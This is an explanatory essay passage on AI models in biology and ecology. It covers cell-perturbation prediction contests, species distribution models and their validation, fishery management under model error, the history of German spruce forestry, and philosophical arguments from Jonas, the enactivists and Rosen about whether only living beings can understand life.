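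Over 1,200 teams took part. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that almost every model did worse than the baseline on the first measure. Since the rules didn't penalise this, the leading teams concentrated on the other two. One team's *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score* (2025) showed that exaggerating every predicted change could raise the score on the third measure. The winning team combined a neural network with simple statistics, such as how often each gene had responded in the training experiments. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes how a regression method from 1970 led the competition for a while and finished 15th.

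According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), the 2026 task was to predict responses in cell lines for which the models had no training data on altered cells. Teams received measurements of the unaltered cells and a list of genes to silence, and could train on any other data they had. Arc used six cell lines, three for the public leaderboard and three for the final test, and scored predictions on six measures to make it harder to win by exploiting one.

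Illumina, which makes sequencing machines, won the Arc virtual cell competition with a new algorithm and its own experimental data from more than 200 cell lines (Illumina, 2026). DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that Illumina scored 0.4399 and that all of the top seven teams used real experiments to find their answers. The win doesn't show how much the algorithm contributed, because a team with the same algorithm and only public data might have finished much lower.

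Transferring a known response to a new type of cell may not need a neural network at all. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models*, studied responses to an immune signal, gut infections and a bacterial toxin. They left out one cell type, or one species, and predicted its response by

predicted average = unaltered average + s × weighted average change in the other types

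The weights are larger for cell types that resemble the missing one before treatment, and s is an estimate of how strongly the missing type will respond. Suppose a gene has an activity of 1.0 in the missing type before treatment. Treatment raises the gene's activity by 2.0 in one similar type, weighted 0.7, and by 3.0 in another, weighted 0.3. The weighted change is 2.3, so if s is 1.5, the prediction is 1.0 + 1.5 × 2.3, or 4.45. A further step widens or narrows the spread of the untreated cells to match the spread expected after treatment.

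On each of four datasets, this method matched or beat the deep learning model scGen on at least eight of nine measures, counting a difference of up to 0.003 as a match. Across all the datasets combined, it also beat biolord and CPA on all nine measures and scPRAM on seven. Most of what the deep models learned in these experiments seems to be which genes respond and how strongly each type of cell responds. But a simple classifier could still tell the predicted cells from real ones almost perfectly, whichever method produced them. Sun and colleagues didn't test the silencing of unfamiliar genes, and they expect their method to fail when a treatment turns cells into a different type.

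### Too few experiments, noisy counts or the wrong objective

The best evidence that models lack interventional data comes from Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' linear model. When they gave it gene embeddings from scGPT or scFoundation, it beat the average but did not consistently beat the version that used only the training data. When they described each altered gene by the effects of silencing it in another cell line, the linear model consistently beat everything else they tested. The model therefore benefited much more from experiments on other cells than from embeddings learned from millions of undisturbed cells.

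Measurement noise is also a serious limit. Cellular Intelligence, a company that builds cell models, announced a study of more than 2,000 combinations of models, tasks and noise levels in which performance fell predictably as noise increased. Many current methods capture fewer than half of a cell's RNA molecules. Noise can also make simple baselines look good, because averaging 100 independent measurements reduces their random error tenfold, while a flexible network may learn patterns in the noise. But noise can't be the whole explanation, since experiments on other cell lines improved predictions despite also being noisy.

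The training objective contributes in two ways. Predicting hidden genes in undisturbed cells doesn't directly train a model to predict what silencing a gene would do. Further training on altered cells can then push the model's predictions towards the average. Suppose silencing a gene raises another gene's activity by 4 in half of the cells and leaves it unchanged in the rest. If the penalty is squared error and the model can't distinguish the two groups, its best prediction is a rise of 2 in every cell, which is wrong for all of them. Li and colleagues observed something like this in scGPT, whose predictions moved closer to the population average the longer they trained it.

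Google DeepMind's *CellGemma* changes the objective by introducing a model that predicts only how a cell's response differs from the average response. The company claims the model captures nearly 50% more biological signal than a simple average. If independent tests confirm this, it will be good evidence that the objective matters, although the improvement could also come from the model's very large training dataset, which included many treated cells.

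The shortage of interventional data has the most direct support of the three explanations, but more experiments can't remove the need for models that generalise. The roughly 20,000 human genes form about 200 million pairs, far too many to test in every type of cell. For most pairs, adding the two genes' separate effects may predict their combined effect well enough. The exceptions are pairs that interact, which the seven models of 2025 identified no better than a baseline that predicts no change.

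## Predicting and managing species and ecosystems

Ecologists cannot remove one species at a time from thousands of forests, the way biologists can silence one gene at a time in thousands of cells, so they rely heavily on records of where people have seen each species. They use these records to predict where a species could live, and managers then have to decide how much to fish, fell or protect.

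### Two ways to map a species

A species distribution model estimates how suitable each place is for a species. Most are correlative. The modeller divides a map into squares, notes the climate and terrain of each one, and marks the squares where somebody has recorded the species. A statistical method then looks for conditions that are more common in the marked squares than on the whole map. In its simplest form, this is a ratio:

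suitability of a condition = share of marked squares with it / share of all squares with it

If 60% of the squares with ladybirds have warm summers, but only 20% of all squares do, warm squares score 3 and the rest score 0.5. Real models combine many conditions, but they make the same kind of comparison.

A mechanistic model starts from the animal's body instead. It calculates how much heat the animal gains from the sun and air, how much water it loses, and how much energy it has left for growth and eggs. Suppose a beetle develops only above 10 degrees and needs 250 degree-days to complete a generation, where a day at 15 degrees counts as five. Sixty days at 15 degrees provide 300 degree-days, which is enough, but sixty days at 13 degrees provide only 180. Researchers have to measure such limits for each species, which takes much more work than downloading sightings.

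The difference between correlative and mechanistic models matters most when conditions change. A ladybird may do well in the warm squares of a map because of the warmth or because a competitor is absent there. A correlative model gives those squares the same score in both cases, although a warmer climate would help the ladybird only in the first. It may also have to make predictions for climates that don't occur on its map, much as the weather model trained without strong cyclones had to forecast them. A mechanistic model can calculate the effect of an unfamiliar temperature, but it may leave out the competitor.

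The records are uneven too, because people report species from the places they visit. *Bias Aware Benchmark for Species Distribution Modeling* (Arens, van Tiel and colleagues, 2026) identifies this bias and the many species with few records as among the most pressing unsolved problems for such models.

### Paintings as predictors

Modellers usually test a species distribution model by hiding some of the recorded locations and checking whether the model gives them high scores. Fourcade, Besnard and Secondi (2018), in *Paintings predict the distribution of species*, examined whether this test would detect a model with no biology in it. They modelled the distributions of 509 European species twice, once with real climate and terrain data and once with variables derived from paintings.

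One of their two measures was the probability that a model ranks a place where the species occurs above one where it doesn't. The other was the true skill statistic:

TSS = share of presences predicted correctly + share of absences predicted correctly − 1

Guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. A model that gets 80% of presences and 70% of absences right scores 0.5.

Most of the models based on paintings counted as good by these measures, and some scored higher than models based on real variables. They scored well because both colours and species tend to occur in patches. If a painting is laid over a map of Europe with blue sky covering Scandinavia, a model of a Scandinavian bird will learn that blue places are suitable. Hidden records scattered across Scandinavia will also be on blue squares, so the model will predict them correctly. But the rule will probably fail if the modeller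 hides all the Scottish records, because nothing connects the colour over Scotland with the birds there.

Fourcade and colleagues found that, on average, testing whether models transfer to other areas better distinguished those built on paintings from those built on real environmental data. They recommend evaluating distribution models only in this way, and interpreting even those results with great caution. Climate does affect where species live, and some of the models that used climate data may have captured how, but a high score on scattered records is poor evidence that they did.

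### Finches in order of beak size

Some learned models capture ecological traits that nobody labelled. In *BioCLIP 2*, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 214 million images of organisms from about 952,000 species and other groups. Each image's label gave the organism's names and biological classification. The network turned images and labels into embeddings, and training moved each image's embedding closer to that of its own label and further from those of other labels.

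BioCLIP 2 was developed from CLIP, a general-purpose model, using training labels that didn't mention beaks or habitats. Its embeddings of Darwin's finches nevertheless lined up by beak size, which CLIP's did not. Its embeddings of freshwater fish also became more distinct from those of other fish as the training set grew. On five tests that went beyond recognising known species, such as classifying a fish's habitat or detecting plant disease, BioCLIP 2's embeddings gave an average accuracy of 57.5%, compared with 42.7% for CLIP's.

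Gu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the classification in the labels. Related species tend to share anatomy, behaviour and habitat, so a network that groups species by relatedness will partly group them by ecology. The labels therefore contained some ecological information indirectly. When the researchers trained a smaller version on scientific names alone, its performance on fish habitats fell by only 1.3%, but a scientific name still includes the genus, which indicates relatedness. Beaks are also visible in photographs, so the network didn't have to infer their size from the labels.

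The network also kept differences within a species, such as those between juveniles and adults, although training rewarded it only for telling species apart. The researchers' proof helps to explain why. If two species differ along one direction in the space of embeddings, juveniles and adults can differ along another without making the species harder to distinguish, so training puts little pressure on the network to remove the difference.

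This is good evidence that a narrow objective can produce broader knowledge. But a finch's beak size matters because it affects which seeds the bird can crack, and the order of the finches alone doesn't show which would starve if a drought left only large, hard seeds.

### What language models know about species

Relations such as which species eat which are easier to find in text. *A Scalable Workflow for Extracting Species Interactions From Ecological Literature* describes using language models to collect interactions among thousands of species from scientific papers. However, a model that can extract such facts from a paper may not recall them without the text.

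In *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information*, Uryu (2025) tested how well five models recalled information about 21,955 species from the Red List, the main international register of extinction risk. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3.

| Task | Average score |
|---|---|
| Classify the species, from kingdom to family | 94.9% |
| Identify the threats to it | 46.4% |
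| List the countries where it lives | 45.6% |
| Give its Red List category | 27.2% |

The best model, GPT-4.1, got only 42.8% of the Red List categories right. The models named an average of 1.7 false threats per species and did better on vertebrates than on invertebrates.

Uryu interprets the results as a gap between knowledge and reasoning, and suggests that the models' architecture is partly responsible, but the test doesn't establish this. Classification was multiple choice, which made it easier, while the models had to judge extinction risk from memory, without the detailed data that assessors use. Uryu also left out models designed for reasoning. The low scores may mostly reflect missing facts about obscure species.

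Dorm, Millard and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models possess some ecological knowledge, but how much?*, found a similar pattern in GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models beat simple baselines by about 20 percentage points at predicting whether a species was present in a place, but beat random guessing by only about 10 points at classifying threats. Neither test covered how the loss of one species would affect another, which managers often need to know. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) describes the use of reasoning models in ecology as still at an early stage.

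### The forecast trap

*The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) uses simulated fisheries to show that managers can make a mistake by choosing the model that forecasts best.

In his first example, striped bass and cormorants both eat river herring. The manager wants to conserve the cormorants while harvesting bass and herring, but can't measure the herring. The simulated ecosystem has three competing species of herring, which both of the manager's models treat as one. Model A forecasts the bass and cormorants accurately. Model B leaves out the bass's dependence on herring, and its forecasts are much worse. Yet the fishing policy based on model B achieves almost the best possible result, while the policy based on model A achieves only 38% of the best possible result. Under the policy based on model A, the animals steadily decline, as the model forecast.

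A second example, with a single fish species, shows how this can happen. The figures below are invented, but they follow the same logic. They give the yearly growth of a fish stock at different sizes, in thousands of tonnes:

| Stock size | True growth | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| 40 | 8 | 16 | 9 |
| 60 | 12 | 24 | 8 |
| 80 | 7 | 14 | 5 |

Model 2 predicts the stock's growth more accurately at every size. But the largest lasting catch comes from keeping the stock at the size where it grows fastest and catching each year's growth. Model 1 predicts twice the actual growth but correctly places the peak at 60, so a manager who uses it keeps the stock there and catches 12 a year. Model 2 places the peak at 40, where the manager catches only 8. Since model 2 predicted 9, its user has little reason to doubt it and never observes how fast the stock would grow at 60.

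Boettiger explains his own result the same way. When chance fluctuations are small and future catches count as much as present ones, the best policy depends only on the population size at which growth peaks. Many inaccurate models can estimate that size correctly, even when a fairly accurate one does not.

Learning from new data didn't solve the problem. Boettiger simulated a fishery manager with two candidate models. The manager began 99% confident in the one that led to the best decisions, then updated this confidence each year according to how well each model forecast. After one update the manager was nearly certain of the other model. The fishery ended up worth 58% less than if the manager had used the first model throughout. With 42 candidate models, the loss was 32%.

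Boettiger acknowledges that the examples don't show how often this happens. He started the manager with strong confidence in the right policy, which real managers may not have. The candidate models also excluded the true one, and with enough data a broader set would have solved the problem in the second example. But nobody has the true model of a real ecosystem, and managers can usually observe only part of the ecosystem.

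Managers still have reason to use forecasts. In *It's time to start using ecological forecasts to manage ecosystems* (2020), Matthew Adams and colleagues found that even uncertain ecological models can help managers decide whether to intervene. Boettiger's remedies are compatible with this. He recommends considering a wider range of models, looking for policies that work acceptably under most of them, and sometimes trying an action that isn't optimal under any of them. In the invented fishery, a few years of lower catches would let the stock grow to 60, which would show that model 2 is wrong.

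### Learning a catch without a forecast

A manager can also make decisions without a forecast. Boettiger's example is a rule that raises the catch slightly whenever the stock has grown and lowers it otherwise. The rule works reasonably well for many growth curves with a single peak, though it isn't optimal. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system towards a reward, can find more sophisticated rules in a similar way.

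In the invented fishery, an agent that tried keeping the stock at 40, 60 and 80 would catch 8, 12 and 7 a year, and could settle on 60 without estimating the growth curve. It would avoid model 2's mistake because it is rewarded for its catch rather than for its forecasts. It would also learn very little about the fish, which fits Harwood and colleagues' finding that the best policy for one goal contains little information about its environment.

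It is difficult to get enough trials, because a real fishery provides one result a year and an agent that explores carelessly could destroy it. Developers therefore have to train the agent largely in simulation. But a simulator is also a model, and if simulated growth peaks at the wrong population size, the agent will learn the wrong catch. Boettiger suggests training the agent on a wide range of simulated fisheries, so that it learns a rule that works in most of them. This seems sensible, but it depends on at least one of them being close enough to the real fishery. He cites successes in Atari games, car racing and nuclear fusion, where developers know the rules or physics far better than anyone knows the dynamics of a fish population. He also warns that these methods are not yet well understood.

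### The German spruce forests

Managers simplified ecosystems long before they had computers. The political scientist James C. Scott (1998), in *Seeing Like a State*, made German forestry the best-known example. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony feared a shortage of wood and wanted to know how much their forests would yield. One forester, Johann Gottlieb Beckmann, sent assistants through a sample plot with coloured nails for five sizes of tree. They put a nail in every tree, and the number of nails left over showed how many trees of each size there were. Mathematicians then calculated how much saleable wood a standard tree, or *Normalbaum*, of each size contained:

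timber = sum over sizes of (number of trees × wood in a standard tree)

A plot with 200 trees of half a cubic metre and 100 trees of 1.5 cubic metres would contain 250 cubic metres of wood. The foresters checked the volumes against real trees and built tables showing how a forest should grow under given conditions.

The tables made forests much easier to manage, and foresters began to plant forests to match them. They cleared the undergrowth and dead wood, and planted trees of one species and age in straight rows. They favoured Norway spruce because it was hardy, grew fast and sold well. A crop could take 80 years to mature. The first crop was a great commercial success.

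But the tables left out most of what kept the soil fertile. Fallen leaves and dead wood return nutrients to the soil, and the insects, birds and mammals that live among them help to build it up. Scott argues that the first spruce crop grew so well largely because it used up soil the old mixed forest had built. He quotes the forester Richard Plochmann, who reported that pure spruce lost 20 to 30% of its production within two or three generations. Trees of the same age and species were also more vulnerable to storms and pests. Foresters later tried to replace some of what they had removed by putting up nest boxes and bringing in spiders and ant colonies.

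Scott's account of the methods draws on the historian Henry Lowood, who also describes how foresters turned the standard tree from an abstraction into a reality. Scott's evidence for the decline is thinner and relies heavily on Plochmann, who called the causes very complex and offered only a simplified explanation. The weather, pollution or the removal of litter by local people could also have changed between one generation of spruce and the next, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment. Scott notes that many of the old forests were already badly degraded, and that the spruce reversed a decline in the wood supply. So even after a loss of 20 to 30%, a spruce plantation might have produced more timber than the forest it replaced. Scott calls the worst cases *Waldsterben*, "forest death", but the word is better known from the 1980s, when Germans used it for damage they blamed on air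 pollution.

Recent losses of Norway spruce support Scott's claim that spruce plantations are fragile, but they aren't evidence that the plantations exhausted their soil either. Organikos' *The New Forestry In Germany* (2022) reproduces part of a report by the journalist Gabriel Popkin, who found brambles covering a hillside where neat rows of spruce had stood four years earlier. He describes climate change as the trigger for the wider dieback.

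### Whether more variables would have helped

The comparison with AI works best for the foresters' goal. They tried to maximise timber revenue, and peasants lost the grazing, food and medicines that the old forest had provided, much as we would expect from the theorem on omitted features.

The comparison with foresters works less well for what they could know. They chose a few variables in advance and calculated by hand, whereas a learning system could take in soil chemistry, leaf litter depth and satellite images, and find a link between these and tree growth that nobody had suspected. Millard, Pili and colleagues argue that foundation models could begin a new era in simulating whole ecosystems. So the fact that yield tables ignored the soil doesn't show that an AI system would have to ignore it too.

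But the records must also cover the conditions that a system needs to compare. If foresters have cleared the undergrowth from every plot, no system can learn from those plots how undergrowth affects the trees. Similarly, 50 years of records from the first plantations could not have revealed a decline that began only with the second 80-year crop. A system with access to soil studies or to data from older plantations elsewhere might still have predicted it.

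Even a planner that foresaw the decline might have planted spruce. Suppose each harvest of mixed woodland is worth 80, while the first harvest of spruce is worth 100 and every later one 75, with 80 years between harvests. If the planner discounts future income by 3% a year, the extra 20 from the first spruce harvest is worth about 1.9 today, while the later losses of 5 per harvest total about 0.05. Without discounting, the mixed woodland's total income would exceed the spruce's only at the sixth harvest, after 480 years.

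## Whether only a living being can understand life

A system with good enough soil data might have predicted the decline of the spruce forests, but it would not have been at risk of dying itself. Foresters need food and air, and can fall ill and die, as trees can. Some philosophers think this difference matters more than any gap in the data. They argue that only a being that has to keep itself alive can understand what living is.

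### Jonas's mathematical God

Hans Jonas gave the classic version of this argument in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). He imagined a God who is a perfect mathematician and knows where every particle is and how it moves. Such a God would miss nothing important about a stone. But an organism remains the same organism while replacing much of its matter. An aphid, for example, takes in sap and gives off water, carbon dioxide and honeydew. Jonas thought this God would see only particles arriving, staying for a while and leaving, and would have no reason to regard the aphid as a whole that keeps itself going. People do regard it this way, because each of us is such a whole and knows hunger and effort from the inside. Jonas concluded that "life can be known only by life".

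This argument claims that an organism is a whole that persists by exchanging its matter with its surroundings, and that only another organism can recognise this. The first claim could be true even if the second is false.

The claim about metabolism seems right. A stone persists because its particles stay in place. An organism, such as an aphid, keeps its form while its matter changes. So does a wave on a pond, but the aphid keeps itself from dying out by feeding and repairing damage, and the wave does nothing of the kind.

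The claim about knowledge is much weaker. God could calculate from the movements of the particles which patterns outlast their matter. He could also calculate what would happen if part of a pattern broke, and find that an aphid's other parts often rebuild the broken one, whereas nothing similar happens in the wave. A defender of Jonas can answer that God would have no reason to look for such patterns. That may be true, but he would still have the information about organisms, and anyone could give him a reason to look by asking him to.

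Being alive doesn't make someone a very reliable judge of what is alive either. *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) repeats Douglas Hofstadter's example of a dot of red light in a San Francisco museum. A simple feedback mechanism moves the dot away whenever a visitor tries to touch it, which makes it easy to see the movement as intentional.

Unlike Jonas's God, a language model learns from text by living people, who have already divided the world into organisms and other things, so it could learn this division from them. Jonas's argument applies better to a network trained only on the positions of unlabelled molecules.

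Jonas also thought that God would not know what hunger is like for the one who is hungry. The calculations above don't provide that knowledge. But this point is about knowing hunger by experiencing it, and it doesn't support the broader claim that an outsider couldn't recognise an organism as a self-maintaining whole.

### Having something at stake

The biologist Francisco Varela and the philosopher Evan Thompson developed ideas like Jonas's into enactivism. On this view, an organism gives things meaning through what it does to stay alive, rather than receiving a ready-made picture of the world. A common example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The sugar would exist without the bacterium, but it is food only because the bacterium needs it. Enactivists conclude that things can have meaning only for a system that has something at stake.

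The example is less simple than it looks, because *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals it can't use, as the biologist Julius Adler showed in 1969. Its receptors respond to a molecule's shape, whether or not the bacterium can use the molecule. An enactivist can reply that swimming towards a useless chemical is a mistake, but only because the bacterium needs food. This is a good reply, and similar to the teleosemantic explanation of how a state can be wrong. In teleosemantics, however, the standard for being wrong comes from a history of selection, while for enactivists it comes from what the organism needs now.

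Many enactivists appeal to organisational closure, in which a system's parts produce and maintain one another, to say more exactly what it takes to have something at stake. Roli and colleagues explain closure in terms of constraints, which direct a process without being used up by it, as enzymes do when they speed up reactions and blood vessels do when they direct the flow of nutrients. In an organism, each constraint depends on others in the same organism for its production or repair. A candle flame helps to keep itself going by melting wax and drawing in air, but it lacks closure because it doesn't make its own wick. Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013) trace a 40-year tradition of treating this kind of organisation as a distinct form of causation that doesn't reduce to physics and chemistry. But a system organised this way could have something at stake even if ordinary physics explained every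 step.

In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran and two colleagues proposed three conditions for being an agent:

1. Individuality: the system itself determines where it ends and its surroundings begin. A bacterium builds its own membrane, whereas an engineer decides whether "the thermostat" includes the boiler.
2. Normativity: its actions can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system. For a bacterium, this standard is whether it survives.
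3. Interactional asymmetry: the system drives some of its exchanges with its surroundings. A swimming bacterium does this, but a leaf in the wind doesn't.

Today's language models do badly on the first two conditions. Developers can run thousands of copies of one model at once, and it is unclear which, if any, is the individual. Developers and users also set the standards by which a model succeeds or fails. A model that runs programs and searches the web arguably meets the third in part.

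In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) group this account with others they consider too permissive, because a flame, a hurricane and a thermostat can also return to a stable state. This criticism seems unfair to the three conditions taken together, since a thermostat fails at least the first two. They propose separating four properties that people often conflate. A system is autonomous if it regenerates the constraints it depends on, and goal-directed if its activity tends to keep it viable. It is an agent if it also adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. It is open-ended if it can change what it measures, what it can do and what counts as success.

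López-Díaz and Gershenson want researchers to test for each property separately, in artificial systems as well as organisms. They also deny that every organism can be distinguished from every possible machine solely by having its own purposes. Enactivism based on their account would have to allow that a machine might one day have something at stake.

### Rosen's argument that life is not computable

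The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen argued for a stricter limit in *Life Itself* (1991). He claimed to prove that no computer program could fully model an organism. His argument starts from a simple description of a cell, which he called a metabolism-repair system, or (M,R)-system. Suppose that machinery f, mainly enzymes, turns raw materials A into products B:

B = f(A)

Enzymes wear out, so something must replace them. Call this repair process Φ, and suppose that it makes new enzymes from the products of metabolism:

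f = Φ(B)

But Φ wears out too. If a third process repaired Φ, the cell would need a fourth to repair the third, and so on forever. Rosen avoided this by letting the products of metabolism do the job:

Φ = B(f)

Everything that does work in the cell comes from inside it, and only the raw materials come from outside. Rosen called this closure to efficient causation. "Efficient cause" is Aristotle's term for what brings a thing about, as opposed to the material it is made of.

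Biologists who study Rosen's work use a small chemical example with three raw materials, S, T and U:

| Reaction | Catalyst |
|---|---|
| S + T → ST | STU |
| ST + U → STU | SU |
| S + U → SU | STU |

Each catalyst is also a product of one of the reactions, so the system is closed. STU has two jobs, because it helps to make both ST and SU. Rosen's proof also used a version of his system in which one component has two jobs, and it depends on the claim that a machine can't work like this. Chu and Ho (2007), in *Computational Realizations of Living Systems*, set out the proof in roughly these steps:

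1. Assume that a living system is closed to efficient causation and is also a machine.
2. In a machine, analysing the whole is the exact reverse of assembling it from parts.
3. A machine has a single largest model, which contains everything there is to know about it.
4. If steps 2 and 3 hold, the system can't be closed.
5. So a living system isn't a machine.

The chemical example shows the reasoning behind step 4 if we replace STU with two catalysts, one for each job. SU then has to make both, so it has two jobs and we must split it as well. The new parts also need something to make them, and however many we add, at least one part has nothing to maintain it.

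### Where the critics attack the proof

In *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*, Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010) say it is uncontroversial that an organism must make its own catalysts. They trace the confusion to the logic Rosen used to establish this closure, and try to clarify the conditions for it, which concern the description of life in step 1.

The regress in step 4 works only if each job in a machine belongs to a separate part. Chu and Ho disputed this in *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life* (2006). They imagined a machine running on one half of a grid of simple cells, like those in the computer game *Life*, while the other half is blank. One of the cells helps to turn the machine's input into its output. If the machine runs in the other half instead, that cell no longer has that job, although it is still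 the same kind of cell. Its job therefore depends on the rest of the grid. If machines don't keep each job in a separate part, then organisms don't differ from machines in this respect.

In their 2007 paper, Chu and Ho argued directly against steps 2 and 3. We can illustrate their objection to step 2 with four ladybirds: a red male, a red female, a yellow male and a yellow female. Colour and sex together identify each ladybird. If analysis were assembly in reverse, we could divide the four into one group whose members all had the same sex and another whose members all had the same colour, but no such division exists. Chu and Ho proved that the same problem arises for every finite system with more than three states.

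Against step 3, Chu and Ho compared two grids that follow the same rules but start in different states. One runs a machine and the other doesn't. The supposed largest model lists the possible states of every cell, so it is the same for both grids and omits whether there is a machine. They concluded that Rosen's theorem is unproven, though it might still be true.

Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, went further and gave a computable system that is closed in Rosen's sense, which contradicts step 4. They used the lambda calculus, a notation in which a function can take any function as its input, including itself. Combining Rosen's three equations gives

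f = [f(A)(f)](f(A))

This defines f in terms of itself, but such equations often have solutions. For example, x = x/2 + 1 has the solution x = 2. The lambda calculus has a standard operator, Y, that solves any equation of the form f = G(f), because Y(G) = G(Y(G)). In programming terms, f outputs a program B, which outputs a program Φ, which outputs f again.

These programs may run forever. Mossio and colleagues suggest that this could explain the disagreement, because Rosen counted something as simulable only if the computation stops. They also admit that we learn nothing interesting about real metabolism from their solution. But in *Simulating a Model of Metabolic Closure*, Cornish-Bowden, Piedrafita Fernández and colleagues report implementing a simple (M,R)-system on a computer.

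Adding time removes the regress more simply. López-Díaz and Gershenson worry that diagrams like Rosen's are timeless, although living things aren't. In a real cell, today's repair process makes tomorrow's enzymes from today's products:

f(tomorrow) = Φ(today) applied to B(today)

If we date the other equations in the same way, each quantity depends only on earlier ones or on ones already calculated for the same day, so a computer can calculate them in order. Enactivists should find this objection to step 4 especially hard to reject, because they insist that life unfolds in time.

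The dispute continues. Mossio and colleagues note that Rosen's defenders rejected Chu and Ho's criticisms as wrong and irrelevant. *Rosen's no-go theorem for regular categories* (Loregian, 2020) offers a new mathematical argument for Rosen's thesis. Mossio and colleagues also concede to Rosen that although a program can simulate parts that build one another, it doesn't build the processor it runs on. They add that life may be uncomputable for other reasons, such as the turbulence inside cells.

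Even a valid proof of Rosen's claim wouldn't show that only living beings can understand life. Roli and colleagues take him to mean that any formal model of an organism will leave out some of its behaviours, though scientists can extend the model to include each one. That limitation would also apply to biologists' models. If biologists can understand bacteria without a complete model, the lack of one doesn't by itself prevent a computer from understanding them.

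### Uses that nobody can list in advance

Roli and colleagues make an argument that doesn't depend on Rosen's mathematics. It concerns affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that things present to an agent with goals. A car's engine block is there to help drive the car, but it can also serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight or a wine rack, and its corners can crack coconuts. Nobody could list every possible use in advance, and we can't deduce one use from another, so we couldn't work out that an engine block opens coconuts from the fact that it makes a good paperweight. Roli and colleagues argue that an algorithm can only work deductively from categories that its designers supplied, explicitly or implicitly. They conclude that organisms can discover new uses but algorithms can't.

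Roli and colleagues apply this to a robot that has to open coconuts and has only an engine block, which it uses as a paperweight. By moving at random, the robot might find that the block is hard and sharp, and that it can push the block to the left. They ask how the robot could know that the first discovery matters and the second doesn't. Learning from rewards might not help either, because opening the coconut may take several steps and the early ones may bring no visible progress.

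AI agents can fail to notice what might be relevant, and those tested in *Causal Discovery Bench* often left out possible causes. But the fact that nobody can list the uses doesn't mean that no algorithm can learn to find them. Nobody can list every photograph of a ladybird either, yet networks recognise ladybirds in photographs taken after the networks were trained, because new photographs share features with old ones.

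New uses can also share features with old ones. Roli and colleagues accept that a program could work out how to open the coconut if it knew that engine blocks have hard, sharp corners, that hitting a breakable thing against such a corner can break it, and that coconuts are breakable. A robot could learn the second fact from stones and walnuts, so nobody would have to tell it that an engine block can open a coconut.

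Roli and colleagues would answer that the new use was already implicit in the robot's categories, so the robot only recombined what it had. But this standard may also rule out human inventions. The first person to crack a coconut on an engine block probably also combines what she knows about hard corners and shells. They hold that human insight goes beyond recombination, and cite mathematicians' descriptions of sudden insight. But how an insight feels doesn't show whether the process behind it is computable.

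Their reply about deep learning has a similar weakness. They say the designers of a deep learning system implicitly fix its possible categories through the algorithm and the training data, and also choose what it optimises. But implicit limits can be very wide. For example, a camera with a fixed number of pixels can photograph objects invented after it was made.

The engine block is a poor test for a language model because the example has been in print since 2022. A better test would give a robot unfamiliar objects and a task that nobody had described, and compare its performance with that of people who had the same experience of the objects. Even a robot that did as well as people might not persuade Roli and colleagues, who concede that it may be impossible to distinguish a sophisticated imitation of agency from real agency by experiment. They prefer their account partly because it also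 explains how organisms maintain and repair themselves. That is a reason to accept it as a theory of organisms, but not a reason to think that a robot that succeeds at the task doesn't understand it.

### Organisms and algorithms

The argument about uses rests on a more general contrast between organisms and algorithms. Roli and colleagues hold that an organism acts partly from its own internal organisation, while an AI system's inputs entirely determine its outputs, or at least their probabilities. This is too simple, because a program with a memory can respond differently to the same input on different days. They could reply that its memory came from earlier inputs, but much of what an animal remembers also came from its surroundings. A better contrast is that an organism, unlike a program, builds the body that stores its memories.

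Johannes Jaeger later added that computers are designed to keep software separate from hardware, whereas organisms have no such division. A company can move a language model to another data centre without changing it, but nobody can move a bacterium's metabolism out of the bacterium.

Roli and colleagues also say that nothing matters to an algorithm, because it can't want anything. The theorems about agents don't address this, since they concern what an agent must represent to achieve goals set by somebody else. But having one's own goals is different from understanding a subject. A biologist who would rather study birds may still understand the aphids her employer tells her to study.

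### The biologist and the bacterium

Functionalists hold that a state counts as mental because of the role it plays, not what it is made of. If this also applies to understanding, a system can understand a process by having and using the right model of it. Biologists understand a great deal about bacteria without being bacteria. For example, they know that *E. coli* swims in a straight line for a while, then tumbles and sets off in a new direction. It compares the current sugar concentration with that of a few seconds earlier, and tumbles less often when the concentration is rising. Biologists discovered this with microscopes, mutant strains and mathematics.

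A forecaster can understand a storm without getting wet. Critics of AI often point out that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. This is a good objection to the claim that simulating a living thing creates one, but it doesn't show that only a living being can understand life.

Jonas could reply that the biologist is alive and, like the bacterium, needs to take in matter and energy. Every biologist is alive, so none can be a counterexample to the claim that only a living being can understand life. But we can ask which parts of a biologist's knowledge depend on being alive. She might guess from her own hunger that bacteria look for food. She couldn't work out from it how they compare chemical concentrations, and it might lead her to expect that they swim only towards things they can use, which Adler showed to be false.

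Harnad's requirement that a system be able to recognise and handle things is easier to defend than Jonas's, because biologists had to handle bacteria. But a robot could handle them without being alive.

### What an enactivist can still claim

An enactivist can give up the claim that only living beings can know about life and still hold that nothing is at stake for today's AI systems. Ma and Narayanan imagined an agent that has to earn money online and stops running if it fails to pay for its server. This agent comes closer than most to having something at stake, but it doesn't make or repair the server, so it isn't closed in the enactivist sense.

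Even if this claim is true, a system could know what is at stake for others. If a parasitic wasp lays an egg in an aphid, that is bad for the aphid, whatever the observer needs. A model could represent how the larva will destroy the processes that keep the aphid alive, and predict which treatments would save it. The model doesn't have to be at risk itself, just as a vet can understand a disease that affects only dogs.

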